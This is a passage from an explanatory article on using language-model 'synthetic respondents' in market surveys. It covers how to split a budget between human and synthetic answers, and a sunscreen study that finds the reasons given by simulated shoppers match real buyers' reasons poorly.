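Suppose a real answer costs $5, a synthetic one costs 1 cent, and the firm has $1,000:

| Correlation | Real people | Synthetic answers | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 198 | 900 | 205 |
| 0.7 | 192 | 4,200 | 360 |

Even with a correlation of 0.7, the firm should spend about 96% of its money on human respondents. The calculation also leaves out the cost of building the personas. A digital twin that takes two hours of someone's time to build costs far more than the cent spent on questioning it.

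A firm with several questions must also decide how many people should answer each. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that, if all questions are equally important and cost the same, the number should be proportional to the square root of the variance left after correction. If that variance is 1 for one question and 0.25 for another, a firm that can afford 300 answers should collect 200 for the first and 100 for the second. The total squared error is then 10% lower than with an even split.

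The firm doesn't know these variances before it surveys anyone. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict them from the wording of the questions, using a statistical model trained on past surveys that have both human and synthetic answers. Together with PPI++, this reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% in the Twin-2K-500 data and 10.5% in the election survey. A bad prediction wastes some of the budget but doesn't bias the results.

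Most of that gain came from allocating the human respondents better, and much of it may be possible without synthetic respondents. Statisticians have known since the 1930s to take more observations where answers vary more. When the synthetic answers remove only a few per cent of the variance, the new rule will usually give nearly the same allocation as that older one.

Firms can also use human answers to fine-tune the model. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers between fine-tuning and correction, and got the least bias with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. A firm shouldn't use the same answers for both, because a model looks more accurate on answers it was trained on.

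### The right rating for the wrong reason

A firm can't tell from an accurate average rating of 3.1 whether shoppers find its tablet too expensive or doubt that it cleans. Synthetic shoppers readily give reasons, and *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* describes a way to check those reasons against people's.

In the study, 94 Indian women rated three sunscreens and explained each rating. One sunscreen was Ayurvedic, one was formulated by a dermatologist and one was an expensive Korean product. Language models without access to the ratings then coded the explanations for seven kinds of reason, such as price, safety and trust in the evidence. Each kind of reason scored +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it counted against buying and 0 if the woman didn't mention it.

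The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the ratings and tested it on women who weren't in the training data. With only information about the woman and the product, its predictions were off by an average of 0.86 points on the five-point scale. Adding the woman's reasons reduced the average error to 0.63 points. Some improvement was likely, because the women wrote their reasons after choosing a rating and may have been justifying it. But the result shows that the coded reasons contain useful information, so good simulated reasons should improve the predictions too.

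The researchers had a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family predict the reasons in 30 difficult cases, without seeing the women's explanations or ratings:

| Reasons used to predict the rating | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Real reasons, shuffled between cases | 1.85 |
| Simulated | 2.28 |

The simulated reasons were worse than no reasons, and worse than reasons taken from the wrong case. The woman had mentioned only about a fifth of the reasons the model listed. The most common problem was repeating the selling points in the product description. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, but a model given a description that mentions turmeric and "Indian skin" is likely to count both in the product's favour.

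The researchers deliberately picked hard cases, so the errors would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. The study also covers only one type of product. Still, the cleaning firm could run a simple version of this check by asking its 200 people to explain their ratings. If the personas praise the tablet for using less plastic while real shoppers complain about waiting for it to dissolve, the firm shouldn't redesign its product around the personas' comments, even if the two average ratings match.
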